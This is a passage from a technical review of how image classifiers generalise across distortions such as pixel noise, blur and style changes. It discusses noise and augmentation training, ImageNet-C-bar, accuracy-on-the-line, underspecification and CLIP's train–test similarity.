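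The networks' confidence was also misleading. It generally fell as images got worse, but rose again under strong uniform noise and some eidolons. ResNet-152 had the highest confidence of the three networks.

Making the network's answers more varied did not fix the failure when Geirhos and colleagues tried it on a ResNet-50 under uniform noise of width 0.1. Instead of always choosing the most probable class, they divided every score by a number called the temperature before applying softmax, then drew the answer at random from the resulting probabilities. At a low temperature, the class with the highest score is nearly always chosen, and at a very high one, all classes become equally likely. When they raised the temperature until the network's answers were as varied as people's, its accuracy fell below 10%, while people scored 75%.

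The result rules out the idea that the network's probabilities contain human-like knowledge that is hidden by always choosing the largest one. But the test was rather weak, because the temperature does not change the order of the classes. If "bottle" has the highest score for every image, it remains the most likely answer at any temperature. A fairer test would subtract a separate constant from each class's score to remove the general preference for "bottle", then check whether pictures of dogs score relatively higher for "dog". Geirhos and colleagues do not report such a test.

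Specialised networks did not collapse onto one class when tested on the distortion they were trained on. They spread their answers almost evenly across the classes, even at distortion levels where their accuracy was low, so a shortage of information in the image does not by itself make a network choose one class over and over. However, the entropy measurements cover only the distortion each network was trained on, so the 6.2% accuracy on the other noise could come from one repeated answer or from varied, mostly wrong ones.

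Caglar and colleagues reanalysed the 2018 data and looked at which classes the mistakes went to:

| Observers | Average accuracy | Share of errors that went to the most common wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56% | 18% |
| Three ImageNet-trained networks | 50–52% | 41–45% |
| "Distortion-trained" networks | 48% | 38% |
| "Specialised" networks | 79% | 15% |
| Networks trained on many distortions | 78% | 15% |

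The "specialised" group seems to consist of networks tested only on the distortion they were trained on, although Caglar and colleagues describe them as tested on all of the distortions. The group has 53 sets of results, exactly as many as if each network had taken only the tests for its own distortion, and its average accuracy of 79% is implausibly high for networks tested mostly on unfamiliar distortions. The much larger "distortion-trained" group probably contains all twenty networks of the 2018 experiment, each tested on everything. If so, networks of the same design spread their errors about as evenly as people do when the distortions are familiar, but concentrate them when most of the tests are unfamiliar. Lower accuracy alone can't easily explain this, since people were not much more accurate than the "distortion-trained" group.

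Caglar and colleagues mainly study one-way confusion, as when a network often mistakes cats for dogs but rarely dogs for cats. They measure its breadth, the share of the 120 pairs of classes with any such imbalance, and its strength, the average size of the imbalance in those pairs. People had imbalances in more pairs than the networks did (breadth was 0.71 for people and 0.54 for all the networks together), but their imbalances were smaller (strength was 0.04 for people and 0.14 for the networks). The 15 newer networks, including those trained to use shape, differed from people in the same way.

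The difference in strength is more reliable than the difference in breadth, because every individual observer's strength was below the range of the ImageNet-trained and "distortion-trained" networks. Breadth grows with the number of trials, and the human figure combines several observers. When Caglar and colleagues reduced the human data to one observer's number of trials, breadth fell to about 0.33. The "specialised" networks had a low strength of 0.03 and a breadth of only 0.50, which Caglar and colleagues see as a third pattern, different from both people and ordinary networks. This pattern may partly reflect how few mistakes these networks made.

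These findings describe how networks fail but don't identify the cause. Caglar and colleagues also tried to link one-way confusions to how efficiently a system preserves information about the correct class as images get worse. In the real data, accuracy accounted for most of the link. They found clearer effects at equal accuracy only in simulations.

### Looking inside the network

If some measurement of a network's internal signals could predict its failures, engineers would not need to test every distortion. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, looked for such measurements in the layer just before the class scores. In that layer, each image is a point in a high-dimensional space, and the images of one class form a cloud. Their measurements included the clouds' effective dimension, which is roughly the number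 of directions in which a cloud spreads, counting only spread that matters for telling classes apart. Another measure, called utility, falls when a network has squeezed the clouds together more than necessary.

Chou and colleagues trained many networks on CIFAR-10, all with test accuracies between 88% and 95%, then tested how useful the networks' features were for recognising new classes. Networks with a lower dimension and utility tended to do worse. In a second experiment, they took pairs of publicly available networks with the same design but different training, and used their measures to predict which would do better on other datasets. Their predictions were right in 92 of 126 cases (73%), whereas choosing the network with the higher ImageNet accuracy was right only 37% of the time.

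But the geometric measures lost their advantage when Chou and colleagues tested networks on distorted CIFAR-10 images instead of new classes. Ordinary test accuracy was then the best predictor, though not always a good one. Test accuracy would have been a poor guide to the 2018 networks, two of which had similar accuracy on uniform noise but were 83 points apart on salt-and-pepper noise. Chou and colleagues compared networks trained on the same images with different settings, so their result may not extend to networks trained on different images. They also did not alter a network's geometry to see whether its performance changed, so even the link between geometry and performance on new classes is only a correlation.

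Yang and colleagues did intervene. They first measured how much a distortion $h$ changes a signal inside a ResNet-18, relative to how much it changes the image $x$:

$$D = \frac{\lVert z(x) - z(h(x)) \rVert}{\lVert x - h(x) \rVert}.$$

A signal counts as robust if $D$ is below a threshold. The share of robust signals was high in the first layers and fell steadily with depth, for both Gaussian noise and fog. By itself, this doesn't show that the unstable signals cause mistakes.

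Yang and colleagues therefore ranked the network's early channels by average $D$ and switched off either the more stable half or the less stable half. In each case, they trained a new final layer on clean images so that the network could adjust to the missing channels. Across 15 distortion types, accuracy dropped less from clean to distorted images when the stable channels remained, so the choice of early channels does affect robustness.

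A network whose accuracy drops less under distortion is not necessarily more accurate on distorted images. A channel that gives the same output for every image is perfectly stable but doesn't help to tell images apart, and a network with many such channels would lose little accuracy under distortion because its accuracy was low to begin with. Yang and colleagues also ranked the channels separately for each distortion, using images with that distortion. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the channels that are stable under uniform noise are also stable under salt-and-pepper noise, as they would need to be for a network trained on one type of noise to do well on the other.

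## Experiments in which training on one distortion helped with others

Training on one kind of noise can improve a network's accuracy on other distortions. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) took a ResNet-50 already trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs and fine-tuned it with Gaussian noise added to half of the photographs in each batch. Its average accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on clean photographs fell by only 0.2 percentage points. Gaussian noise is one of ImageNet-C's 15 distortion types, so some of this gain came from testing the network on the same distortion it was trained on. But accuracy also rose on the 12 types that aren't noise, from 42.3% to 47.1%.

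### Gains by distortion type and noise strength

Rusak and colleagues also fine-tuned a network on speckle noise, which is stronger in the brighter parts of a picture. Speckle noise isn't one of the 15 types, so this network gives a fairer test of transfer to other kinds of noise. These are some of the accuracies, averaged over the five levels:

| Test distortion | Ordinary training | Speckle noise | Gaussian noise |
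|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 29% | 55% | 58% |
| Impulse noise | 24% | 49% | 57% |
| Defocus blur | 39% | 43% | 47% |
| Frosted glass blur | 27% | 32% | 38% |
| Pixelation | 45% | 49% | 55% |
| JPEG compression | 53% | 58% | 62% |
| Snow | 33% | 34% | 35% |
| Fog | 46% | 46% | 44% |
| Low contrast | 39% | 41% | 39% |

The row for impulse noise, the colour version of salt-and-pepper noise, is the closest to the transfer that failed in 2018. Training on speckle noise doubled accuracy on impulse noise. For the Gaussian-trained network, about three-fifths of the total gain on the benchmark came from the three noise types. It got slightly worse at fog and no better at low contrast, much as Yin and colleagues' frequency explanation would predict.

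The strength of the training noise made a large difference. The best standard deviation was about 0.5, stronger than any Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C, where the standard deviation runs from 0.08 to 0.38. Rusak and colleagues also trained a network on a mixture of the benchmark's five strengths. It was more accurate than the network trained at 0.5 on Gaussian noise (67% against 58%) but less accurate on the 12 other types of distortion (45.2% against 47.1%). They chose the value of 0.5 by looking at ImageNet-C scores, so the reported gain is probably a little too large.

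### Adversarial noise training

Rusak and colleagues then asked whether a program could find more useful noise than Gaussian noise. A second, very small network, called the generator, turns random numbers into noise. It handles each pixel separately, so the noise at one pixel is independent of the noise at its neighbours, but it can change how often each value occurs. The program scales the result to a fixed overall size, about that of Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5.

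The generator and the classifier have opposite goals:

$$\min_\theta \max_\phi\; \mathbb{E}\big[L(f_\theta(x+\delta_\phi),\,y)\big].$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the classifier with weights $\theta$, $\delta_\phi$ is noise from a generator with weights $\phi$, and $L$ is the loss on photograph $x$ with class $y$. The program alternates between changing the generator's weights to raise the loss and the classifier's weights to lower it. Half of each batch stays clean, 30% gets noise from the current generator, and 20% gets noise from earlier versions so that the classifier stays robust to them. Three times per epoch, the program replaces the generator with a new one trained from scratch, because an old one can get stuck on noise that no longer raises the loss much.

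This procedure raised accuracy to 51.1% on all of ImageNet-C and 47.7% without the noise types. Leaving out the noise from earlier generators lowered those figures by 2.2 and 1.2 points. A second version let the generator produce patterns up to three pixels wide, which look a bit like snowflakes, and accuracy on snow rose from 36% to 39%. But on the non-noise distortions, the procedure added only 0.6 points over training with plain Gaussian noise.

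Its effect on noise itself was much larger. Rusak and colleagues measured how much noise it took to make each network misclassify a typical photograph, as the length of the difference between the clean and noisy images:

| Training | Gaussian noise | Uniform noise | Adversarial noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.0 | 39.1 | 15.7 |
| Gaussian noise | 74.8 | 74.9 | 31.8 |
| Adversarial noise | 136.7 | 137.0 | 95.4 |

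A network trained on Gaussian noise gained as much tolerance to uniform noise as to Gaussian noise. Equal tolerance would be expected if these networks mostly average over many pixels. But noise power can't be the only factor, because adversarial noise of smaller magnitude fooled every network.

### Possible reasons for the different result in 2018

Rusak and colleagues point out that the 2018 experiment used "vastly higher noise severities". The noise was considerably stronger relative to the picture, though not that strong in absolute terms. At the level used in the transfer test, the uniform noise had a standard deviation of 0.20, but the photographs had only 30% contrast. Stretching them back to full contrast would increase the noise to about 0.67, compared with 0.38 for the strongest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C.

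The strength of the noise is probably not the whole explanation, because Jang and colleagues found transfer even after training on severe noise. They fine-tuned VGG-19 on a mix of noise-free photographs and photographs in heavy Gaussian noise. The noisy images were 20% photograph and 80% noise, which gives the same ratio of noise to contrast, about 0.67. They then tested the network on salt-and-pepper images made with the 2018 procedure. It did well on these images, and clearly better than a network trained without noise.

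Clean photographs in the training set can't be the whole explanation either. In 2018, adding them to the uniform-noise training left accuracy on salt-and-pepper noise at chance. Clean photographs might still help when combined with something else, such as pretraining.

Pretraining is a plausible explanation for the difference. The 2018 networks started from random weights, while those of Rusak and colleagues and Jang and colleagues could already recognise clean photographs before they were trained on noise. Rusak and colleagues also tried training with noise from scratch, for 120 epochs, and report worse results than with fine-tuning, but they give no figures. They also compared their method with that of Ford and colleagues, who had trained a different network, InceptionV3, from scratch with noise of varying strength on every image. That training raised accuracy on ImageNet-C by 3.9 points,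 while the same design gained 7.9 points when it was fine-tuned with half the images clean and the noise strength fixed. Because the two methods differed in all three respects, the comparison does not show how much pretraining contributed.

The type of training noise may also matter, though it has received less attention. Jang and colleagues describe the network that failed in 2018 as trained on Gaussian noise, but it was trained on uniform noise. Training on Gaussian noise could generalise better, because in the 101-pixel example the best rule for Gaussian noise also worked under salt-and-pepper noise, while the best rule for uniform noise didn't. The networks also differ in design, since the original VGG-19 has no batch normalisation and so no stored statistics that could be out of date.

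The scoring method matters less than it might seem. An average over 15 distortions can rise while accuracy on one difficult distortion stays at chance, but accuracy on impulse noise, the closest match to that difficult case, more than doubled. Of these differences, only the addition of clean images has been tested separately on the 2018 noises. Nobody seems to have changed the failed network's pretraining, the contrast of its photographs or its type of noise one at a time.

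Transfer was also uneven within a single study. When Jang and colleagues trained a network on only Gaussian noise or only cloudy, blotchy noise, it improved on that noise but not on the other. Training on the cloudy noise helped the network with high-pass filtered photographs but made it somewhat worse on blurred ones.

### Similarity between training and test distortions

One explanation for such a patchy record is that training helps when some of the training images happen to resemble the test images. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, tested this for augmentation, the practice of altering training images at random. They measured how an alteration changes an image from the point of view of an ordinary trained network. For an alteration $t$, let $f(t)$ be the average change it produces in the network's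 last layer before the class scores. The distance between a training scheme and a test distortion $c$ is then

$$d = \min_{a}\,\lVert f(a) - \bar{f}(c)\rVert,$$

where $a$ runs over 100,000 random alterations from the scheme and $\bar{f}(c)$ is the average over random examples of the distortion.

The formula uses the closest alteration rather than the average one because networks need surprisingly few relevant examples to handle a distortion. When Mintun and colleagues trained a network on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, its error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it.

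One study took nine common alterations, such as shifting, rotating and inverting bright pixels, and trained a network on CIFAR-10 with each of the 512 possible combinations. It then compared each network's error on a distortion with the distance between its training images and the distorted images. For 12 of the 15 distortion types, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so networks with closer training images usually made fewer errors. Brightness was an exception. Some of the helpful pairs make sense in hindsight. Overlaid copies of a slightly shifted photograph look like motion blur, and inverting bright pixels, like impulse noise, puts very bright spots into a picture.

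Such a correlation doesn't prove that similarity is the cause. A scheme with more alterations is more likely to include one close to any given distortion, but it might also help by making the training harder or more varied. Mintun and colleagues therefore built a new test, ImageNet-C-bar, from distortions that lie far from those in ImageNet-C. They made 30 candidates, kept the ten most distant, and adjusted the levels so that the new test would be about as hard as the old one for an ordinary network. They fixed this procedure before looking at any augmentation method's results. If the methods had produced general robustness, they should have done equally well on both tests.

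| Training of ResNet-50 | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C-bar | Gain over ordinary training, old and new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 and 2.0 points |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7 and 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 and 1.1 |
| Adversarial noise | 48.8% | 53.9% | 9.3 and 3.8 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 and 5.3 |
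| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 and 9.4 |

AutoAugment alters photographs using combinations of changes that a search program chose for accuracy on clean images. Patch Gaussian adds Gaussian noise to square patches of each photograph, and DeepAugment passes each photograph through another network whose internal signals are randomly damaged. Every method lost some of its advantage on the new test. Patch Gaussian lost nearly all of it, while DeepAugment combined with AugMix kept more than half.

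Mintun and colleagues also tested five models that don't rely mainly on augmentation. The models' error rates on the new distortions ranged from 3.4 points lower to 1.1 points higher than on the original ones, so the new distortions aren't simply harder for robust models.

Even the remaining gains depend heavily on a few distortions. Every method helped with "blue noise sample", which resembles impulse noise but which the distance measure had scored as far away, apparently by mistake. The measure reflects similarity as computed by a network, and people may judge similarity differently. Without blue noise sample and a checkerboard pattern, the error is 57.4% for ordinary training, 57.2% for Patch Gaussian, 55.8% for adversarial noise and 54.3% for AugMix.

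### AugMix and the rule against training on the test

AugMix, a method from Hendrycks and colleagues, is a good case for asking whether researchers really keep training and test distortions apart. It applies short random chains of alterations to copies of a photograph and blends the results. Training uses two such blends per photograph and penalises the network if its class probabilities differ between the blends and the original. *Diverse Gaussian Noise Consistency Regularization for Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis, 2021) lists the nine alterations, which include rotating, shifting, reducing the number of colour levels ("posterize") and stretching the contrast automatically. Hendrycks and colleagues left out changes to contrast, brightness, colour and sharpness because ImageNet-C contains similar distortions.

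The two sets have no distortion names in common, but some of their distortions look alike. Rusak and colleagues show that a posterized photograph looks much like one with heavy JPEG compression, and that blends of shifted copies look like blur. In their comparison, AugMix reached 54% accuracy on motion blur, up from 39% with ordinary training, while no other method exceeded 47%.

AugMix kept about 60% of its gain on ImageNet-C-bar, so its robustness does extend beyond the distortions in ImageNet-C. But its ImageNet-C score alone overstates how well it would do on an unfamiliar distortion. The same is true of methods that train on noise. Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis report better accuracy under "unforeseen" noise after training with Gaussian noise of random strength, but their benchmarks include Gaussian noise and closely related types.

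Mintun and colleagues suggest that researchers split distortions into training, validation and test sets, as they do photographs, with dissimilar distortions in each. Overfitting is easy with only 15 types in ImageNet-C and about ten basic alterations in a typical method. ImageNet-C includes four extra distortions for validation (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and colour saturation), but they consider these too similar to the main 15 to be much use. This similarity also slightly weakens the speckle noise result, because the test includes three other kinds of pixel noise, though not speckle noise itself.

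### Noise-trained networks and human vision

If noise training makes networks robust in the way people are, the same images should be difficult for both. Jang and colleagues had 20 people watch 800 photographs slowly emerge from Gaussian noise and stop each one when they recognised the object. The researchers compared that noise level with the level at which VGG-19 became reliable on the same photograph. The correlation was 0.24 for a network without noise training and 0.53 for one trained on both Gaussian and cloudy noise. Between two groups of people, it was 0.94. The noise-trained network also matched brain activity better than the network without noise training, in scans of eight people looking at clean and noisy objects.

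Noise training left the network's first layer almost unchanged. Most of the improvement appeared in the middle and later layers, where the disturbance from Gaussian noise shrank from one layer to the next, rather than growing as it had in the ordinary network. So the noise-trained network had not just learned to blur its input at the start.

These comparisons used noise that the network had trained on, so they provide little evidence about transfer. Jang and colleagues tested transfer in a smaller experiment, using 102 web photographs of vehicles in bad weather and 102 in clear conditions. A version of VGG-19 trained with both kinds of artificial noise on all 1,000 ImageNet classes did no better than the ordinary network on the clear photographs. It did significantly better on the bad-weather photographs, at least those that people had rated as moderately or very noisy. The distortions added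 in training did not include real rain or snow, although falling snow somewhat resembles pixel noise.

### Blur and training schedules modelled on infants

Blur is much more common in human vision than pixel noise, because everything outside the centre of gaze reaches the brain at low resolution. Jang and Tong (2024), in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, trained eight network designs from random starting weights on ImageNet photographs. In the stronger of two versions of the training, a fifth of the images were clear and the rest had one of four levels of Gaussian blur. They tested the networks on 19 distortions (the 15 in ImageNet-C and the four extra ones), and accuracy improved significantly on 14.

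Some of that is unsurprising, since Gaussian blur is one of the 19 and four others are also kinds of blur. But the networks also got much better at all four kinds of pixel noise, which look nothing like blur. Training on strong blur did not help with low contrast, colour saturation, spatter or weather. The improvement on noise shows that transfer doesn't require pretraining on clean photographs. It also conflicts with Dodge and Karam's finding that fine-tuning on blur left accuracy on noise unchanged. Their network, photographs and training procedure were different, so the reason for the conflict is unclear.

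Newborns see everything blurred, and their vision sharpens over the first years of life. *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (Raj and Gandhi, 2025) imitates this by starting training with strongly blurred images and halving the blur in steps. On CIFAR-10, the network trains for 13 epochs with a blur of 2 pixels, 27 with a blur of 1 pixel, and 160 with mostly sharp images. A network trained only on sharp images in the last stage soon loses its ability to handle blur, so about a fifth of the images in that stage are still blurred. Compared with ordinary training, the schedule reduced the average error on distorted images by up to 8.3% on CIFAR-10 and 4.4% on a 100-class part of ImageNet.

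Raj and Gandhi say that the training does not conflict with the test because the test contains no Gaussian blur, but four of the 15 distortion types in the test are other kinds of blur. The noise, weather and digital distortions are less like the training images, so a gain on those would be better evidence of transfer than a gain in the overall average.

Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, modelled how human sharpness, contrast sensitivity and colour vision develop from birth to age 25. They report that networks trained this way are more resistant to distortions and rely far more on shape. On a set of 1.5 million photographs, one version of ResNet-50 chose shape over texture in 70% of conflicting pictures, compared with 34% after ordinary training, and was also 2 percentage points more accurate on normal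 photographs. Contrast mattered more than blur. In a smaller experiment, the contrast schedule alone raised the share of shape choices to 73%, while the blur schedule alone raised it to 41%.

Presenting the same alterations in random order produced a weaker preference for shape, so the order itself has some effect. But that control measured shape preference, which does not reliably indicate robustness. The training also includes blur and loss of faint detail, so tests with blur or low contrast are closer to what the network has seen than tests with pixel noise.

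### Robustness copied from another network

*BIRD* (Pogoncheff and Beyeler, 2025) uses two networks, a teacher and a student. The teacher trains on images with the 15 main distortions of ImageNet-C. The student, which is the network under test, trains only on clean images from a different collection with more classes. While it learns to classify them, an extra term in its loss trains it to arrange the images as the teacher does, so that two pictures with similar signals in the teacher also have similar signals in the student.

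The test used the four extra distortions, which neither network had trained on. With a teacher trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-100, average accuracy over clean and distorted images rose from 52.0% to 57.4%, though accuracy on clean images fell by about two points. Across three network designs, BIRD closed about a third of the gap to a student trained directly on distorted images, while the next best method closed a sixth.

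The student wasn't trained on similar distortions, but the teacher was, which could explain the teacher's robustness. Speckle noise is close to the Gaussian and shot noise in the teacher's training, and Gaussian blur is close to the defocus blur. Spatter and colour saturation have less obvious counterparts. Pogoncheff and Beyeler report that BIRD beat a method that copies the teacher's signals directly on all four types, so the benefit probably isn't limited to the two that closely resemble the teacher's training distortions. A stricter test would use distortions chosen to be unlike the teacher's 15, as in ImageNet-C-bar.

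## Comparisons across many models and the effect of web-scale training data

Most people who use an image classifier pick a finished model rather than train one on chosen distortions. They often choose the model with the highest accuracy on ordinary photographs and hope it also works on other images. This is a sound way to choose for many kinds of image changes, although it would have been useless for the 2018 specialists.

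### Does ordinary accuracy predict accuracy under shift?

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Some conditions were artificial distortions, and others were natural shifts, meaning unedited photographs collected differently from ImageNet's. For one natural test set, ImageNetV2, researchers repeated ImageNet's collection procedure as closely as they could. All 78 models with ordinary training did worse on ImageNetV2 than on the original test set, but their accuracy on one set predicted their accuracy on the other almost perfectly ($r^2$ = 1.00 to two decimals). For ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual positions and from unusual angles, $r^2$ was 0.95.

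If a model does better under a shift, then, it may just be a better model all round. Taori and colleagues give the example of a model that falls from 80% to 75% under a shift, and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second has the higher accuracy under the shift but loses almost three times as much. They therefore measure effective robustness,

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f)),$$

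where $\text{acc}_1$ and $\text{acc}_2$ are the model's accuracies on ordinary and shifted images, and $\beta$ is the shifted accuracy that ordinary models with the same $\text{acc}_1$ typically reach.

By this measure, most methods for making models robust did little or nothing for natural shifts. Several helped with artificial distortions, but a model's effective robustness to distortions was only weakly related to its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (r = 0.24). Only larger and more varied training sets helped on several natural shifts, and on sets like ImageNetV2 the gain was one or two percentage points. More data didn't always help, since a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images gained nothing.

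Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, extended the comparison to more than 3,000 models, including old methods such as nearest neighbours, and to satellite images and wildlife camera pictures. On many shifts the accuracies fell on a straight line after the researchers rescaled both axes with $\Phi^{-1}$, which converts a percentage into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For CIFAR-10 photographs with added fog, $R^2$ was 0.99. Changing a model's size, training time or number of training images moved it along the line but not off it.

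Miller and colleagues also offer a simple theory of the line. Suppose two classes of images form Gaussian clouds with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same spread $\sigma$ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ then has accuracy $\Phi(\theta\cdot\mu / \sigma\lVert\theta\rVert)$. Let the shift multiply the distance between the classes by $\alpha$, multiply the spread by $\gamma$, and push the class means in some random direction. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to $\theta$, so the push hardly matters, and

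$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_Q) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_P).$$

If $\alpha/\gamma$ is 0.8, a classifier with 90% accuracy falls to about 85%, and one with 99% falls to about 97%. The ratio depends on the shift and not on the classifier, so all classifiers lie on the same line.

Pixel noise is an exception to the pattern. With Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10, $R^2$ was only 0.44. The theory suggests that this is because real images vary more in some directions than in others. For example, a classifier that uses a feature with class means of ±1 and a spread of 1 is right 84% of the time, and so is one that uses a feature with class means of ±0.1 and a spread of 0.1. If noise with a spread of 1 is added to each feature, the first classifier drops to 76% and the second to 54%, which is nearly chance. Their original accuracies could not have predicted this difference. Fine detail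 in photographs is faint, like the second feature. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same covariance as the photographs, so that faint features received only faint noise, $R^2$ rose to 0.93.

They report an even worse case from medicine. Networks trained to find tumours in tissue slides from some hospitals all had 95% accuracy on slides from those hospitals, but their accuracy on slides from a new hospital ranged from about 50% (chance level) to 95%.

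### Equal accuracy, different robustness

The tumour networks, like the two classifiers in the introduction, do equally well on familiar images but differ on others. This problem is called underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) explains it with a standard model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at the transmission rate minus the recovery rate, which is one divided by the length of the illness. A transmission rate of 0.3 a day with a ten-day illness produces the same early curve as 0.45 a day with a four-day illness, since both grow at 0.2 a day. But at the peak, about 30% of the population would be ill in the first case and about 12% in the second.

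D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same problem in vision by training 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on 300 million images. The table gives average accuracies, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets. The distortions are at ImageNet-C's strongest level.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
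|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Low contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50s performed almost identically on ordinary photographs, but their performance varied over twenty times as much on pixelated ones. How well a copy did on ordinary photographs did not predict how well it did under distortion. A spread of 2.4 points also suggests that the random seed alone could account for the small gap between the two held-out accuracies in the 2018 experiment.

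This is consistent with the straight lines because Miller and colleagues compared models whose accuracies covered a wide range, while D'Amour and colleagues deliberately compared models with almost the same accuracy. If shifted accuracies are spread evenly over 50 points, a random scatter of 2.4 points around the line reduces $R^2$ only to about 0.97. The more accurate of a ResNet-50 and a BiT should therefore do better on pixelated images, but someone choosing between two ResNet-50s at 75.9% should test them on those images.

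The kind of shift also matters, as the faint-feature example shows, and so does the training data. Miller and colleagues limit their claim to models trained on the same distribution. Pretraining on other data sometimes moved models off the line, as it did with the wildlife pictures, and sometimes left them on it. The 2018 networks were trained on different distortions, so there was little reason to expect them to share a line. Since 2020, models have also differed most in their training data.

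### Models overtake people on the older distortions

In the first large test of such models against people, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues collected 85,120 trials from 90 people on 17 sets of altered images. They took twelve sets from the 2018 experiments and showed the same images to several observers, which the earlier study had not done. They also cropped the images so that people and networks saw the same part. The other five sets were sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, photographs repainted in the style of a painting, and pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture. People again saw each image for 200 ms.

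Two of the 52 models had a higher average accuracy than people across the 17 sets. One was a large vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of patches, trained on 14 million images. The other was Noisy Student, a convolutional network trained on 300 million images labelled by another network, which exceeded human accuracy by a wide margin. CLIP, which OpenAI had trained to match 400 million web images with their captions, scored just below people.

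The best models were more accurate than people on 12 of the 17 sets, including uniform noise, low contrast, rotation and all three kinds of eidolon. People were still more accurate on blur, sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings and pictures with conflicting shape and texture. None of the sets used salt-and-pepper noise, so the comparison that the 2018 paper had based on informal impressions was still unresolved.

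Training set size had the largest effect. Network design also helped, since vision transformers trained on ImageNet's standard million images did better than most convolutional networks trained on the same data. Changing only the training goal did much less. Among five adversarially trained networks, those with heavier adversarial training did worse on random distortions, and rotating the image by 90 degrees halved the group's accuracy. Eight networks trained without labels did about as well as ordinary ones, except for three versions of SimCLR, which did unusually well on uniform noise, low contrast and high-pass filtering. SimCLR is trained on photographs altered by cropping, colour changes and Gaussian blur, and Geirhos and colleagues found the same advantage in ordinary networks trained with these alterations. This is another case where training on images without added noise improved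 accuracy on pixel noise.

CLIP's success was harder to explain, but its training method seems to have worked only in combination with the vision transformer. A ResNet-50 trained with the same method did very badly on altered images, so the captions alone weren't the reason. Better labels probably weren't the reason either, since training a ResNet-50 on CLIP's labels for ImageNet made it no more robust.

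On the five datasets where people were more accurate than the models, the more accurate a model was, the more its mistakes fell on the same images as people's. There was no such trend on the other twelve datasets. Noisy Student, the most accurate model, had one of the lowest error consistencies with people.

### Removing similar images from web data

The models with the most data had probably trained on some of the alterations in the test. In a footnote, Geirhos and colleagues say they think CLIP's training data probably included more greyscale and low-contrast images than ImageNet does, though they doubt it included eidolons.

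To separate generalisation from familiarity, a researcher can remove training images that resemble the test images and train the model again. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues did this for changes of style, such as sketches and paintings, in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023). They started from a deduplicated version of LAION-400M with about 200 million images. They measured how similar two images are by comparing their CLIP embeddings, which reflect both content and style.

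LAION-400M contained many close matches to the test sets. It had near duplicates of 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white sketches, while ImageNet's own training set had near duplicates of 0.04%. CLIP's accuracy also rose with similarity, from 35% on sketches with no close match in the training data to 69% on sketches with a duplicate. This correlation doesn't show that the matches raised accuracy, because sketches with many lookalikes on the web may also be more typical and easier to classify.

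The retraining experiment is better evidence. For each test image $t$, Mayilvahanan and colleagues found its closest match in ImageNet's training set and removed every LAION image that was closer still:

$$\text{remove } x \text{ if } s(t,x) > \max_{x' \in \text{ImageNet}} s(t,x'),$$

where $s$ is the similarity. After this, no test image was more familiar to CLIP than to an ImageNet network, at least by this measure. Removing such images for six test sets at once took out about 12 million images, or 6% of the total. CLIP's accuracy fell only marginally. Close matches to the test pictures therefore couldn't explain most of its advantage.

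But a training set without near copies of a test sketch can still contain many other sketches. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues set out to remove the whole style. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, as renditions (such as sketches, paintings and clip art) or as ambiguous, and used most of them to train programs that sorted the rest of LAION. They made the programs strict enough that about 98% of the images selected for each group would belong there. At least 7.9% of LAION's 200 million images were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet. In the set from the 2023 experiment, at least 6.4% of the images, or about 12 million, were still renditions.

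They then trained CLIP on 57 million images that the programs had classed as natural. This model did clearly worse on renditions than ordinary CLIP, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion" of generalising to new styles. That conclusion is a little strong, because their experiments with mixtures of natural images and renditions also found some transfer between the two. Still, the result affects how earlier scores should be interpreted. The largest effective robustness that Taori and colleagues found for models with extra training data was 29 points, on a set of renditions, and such models may well have trained on renditions.

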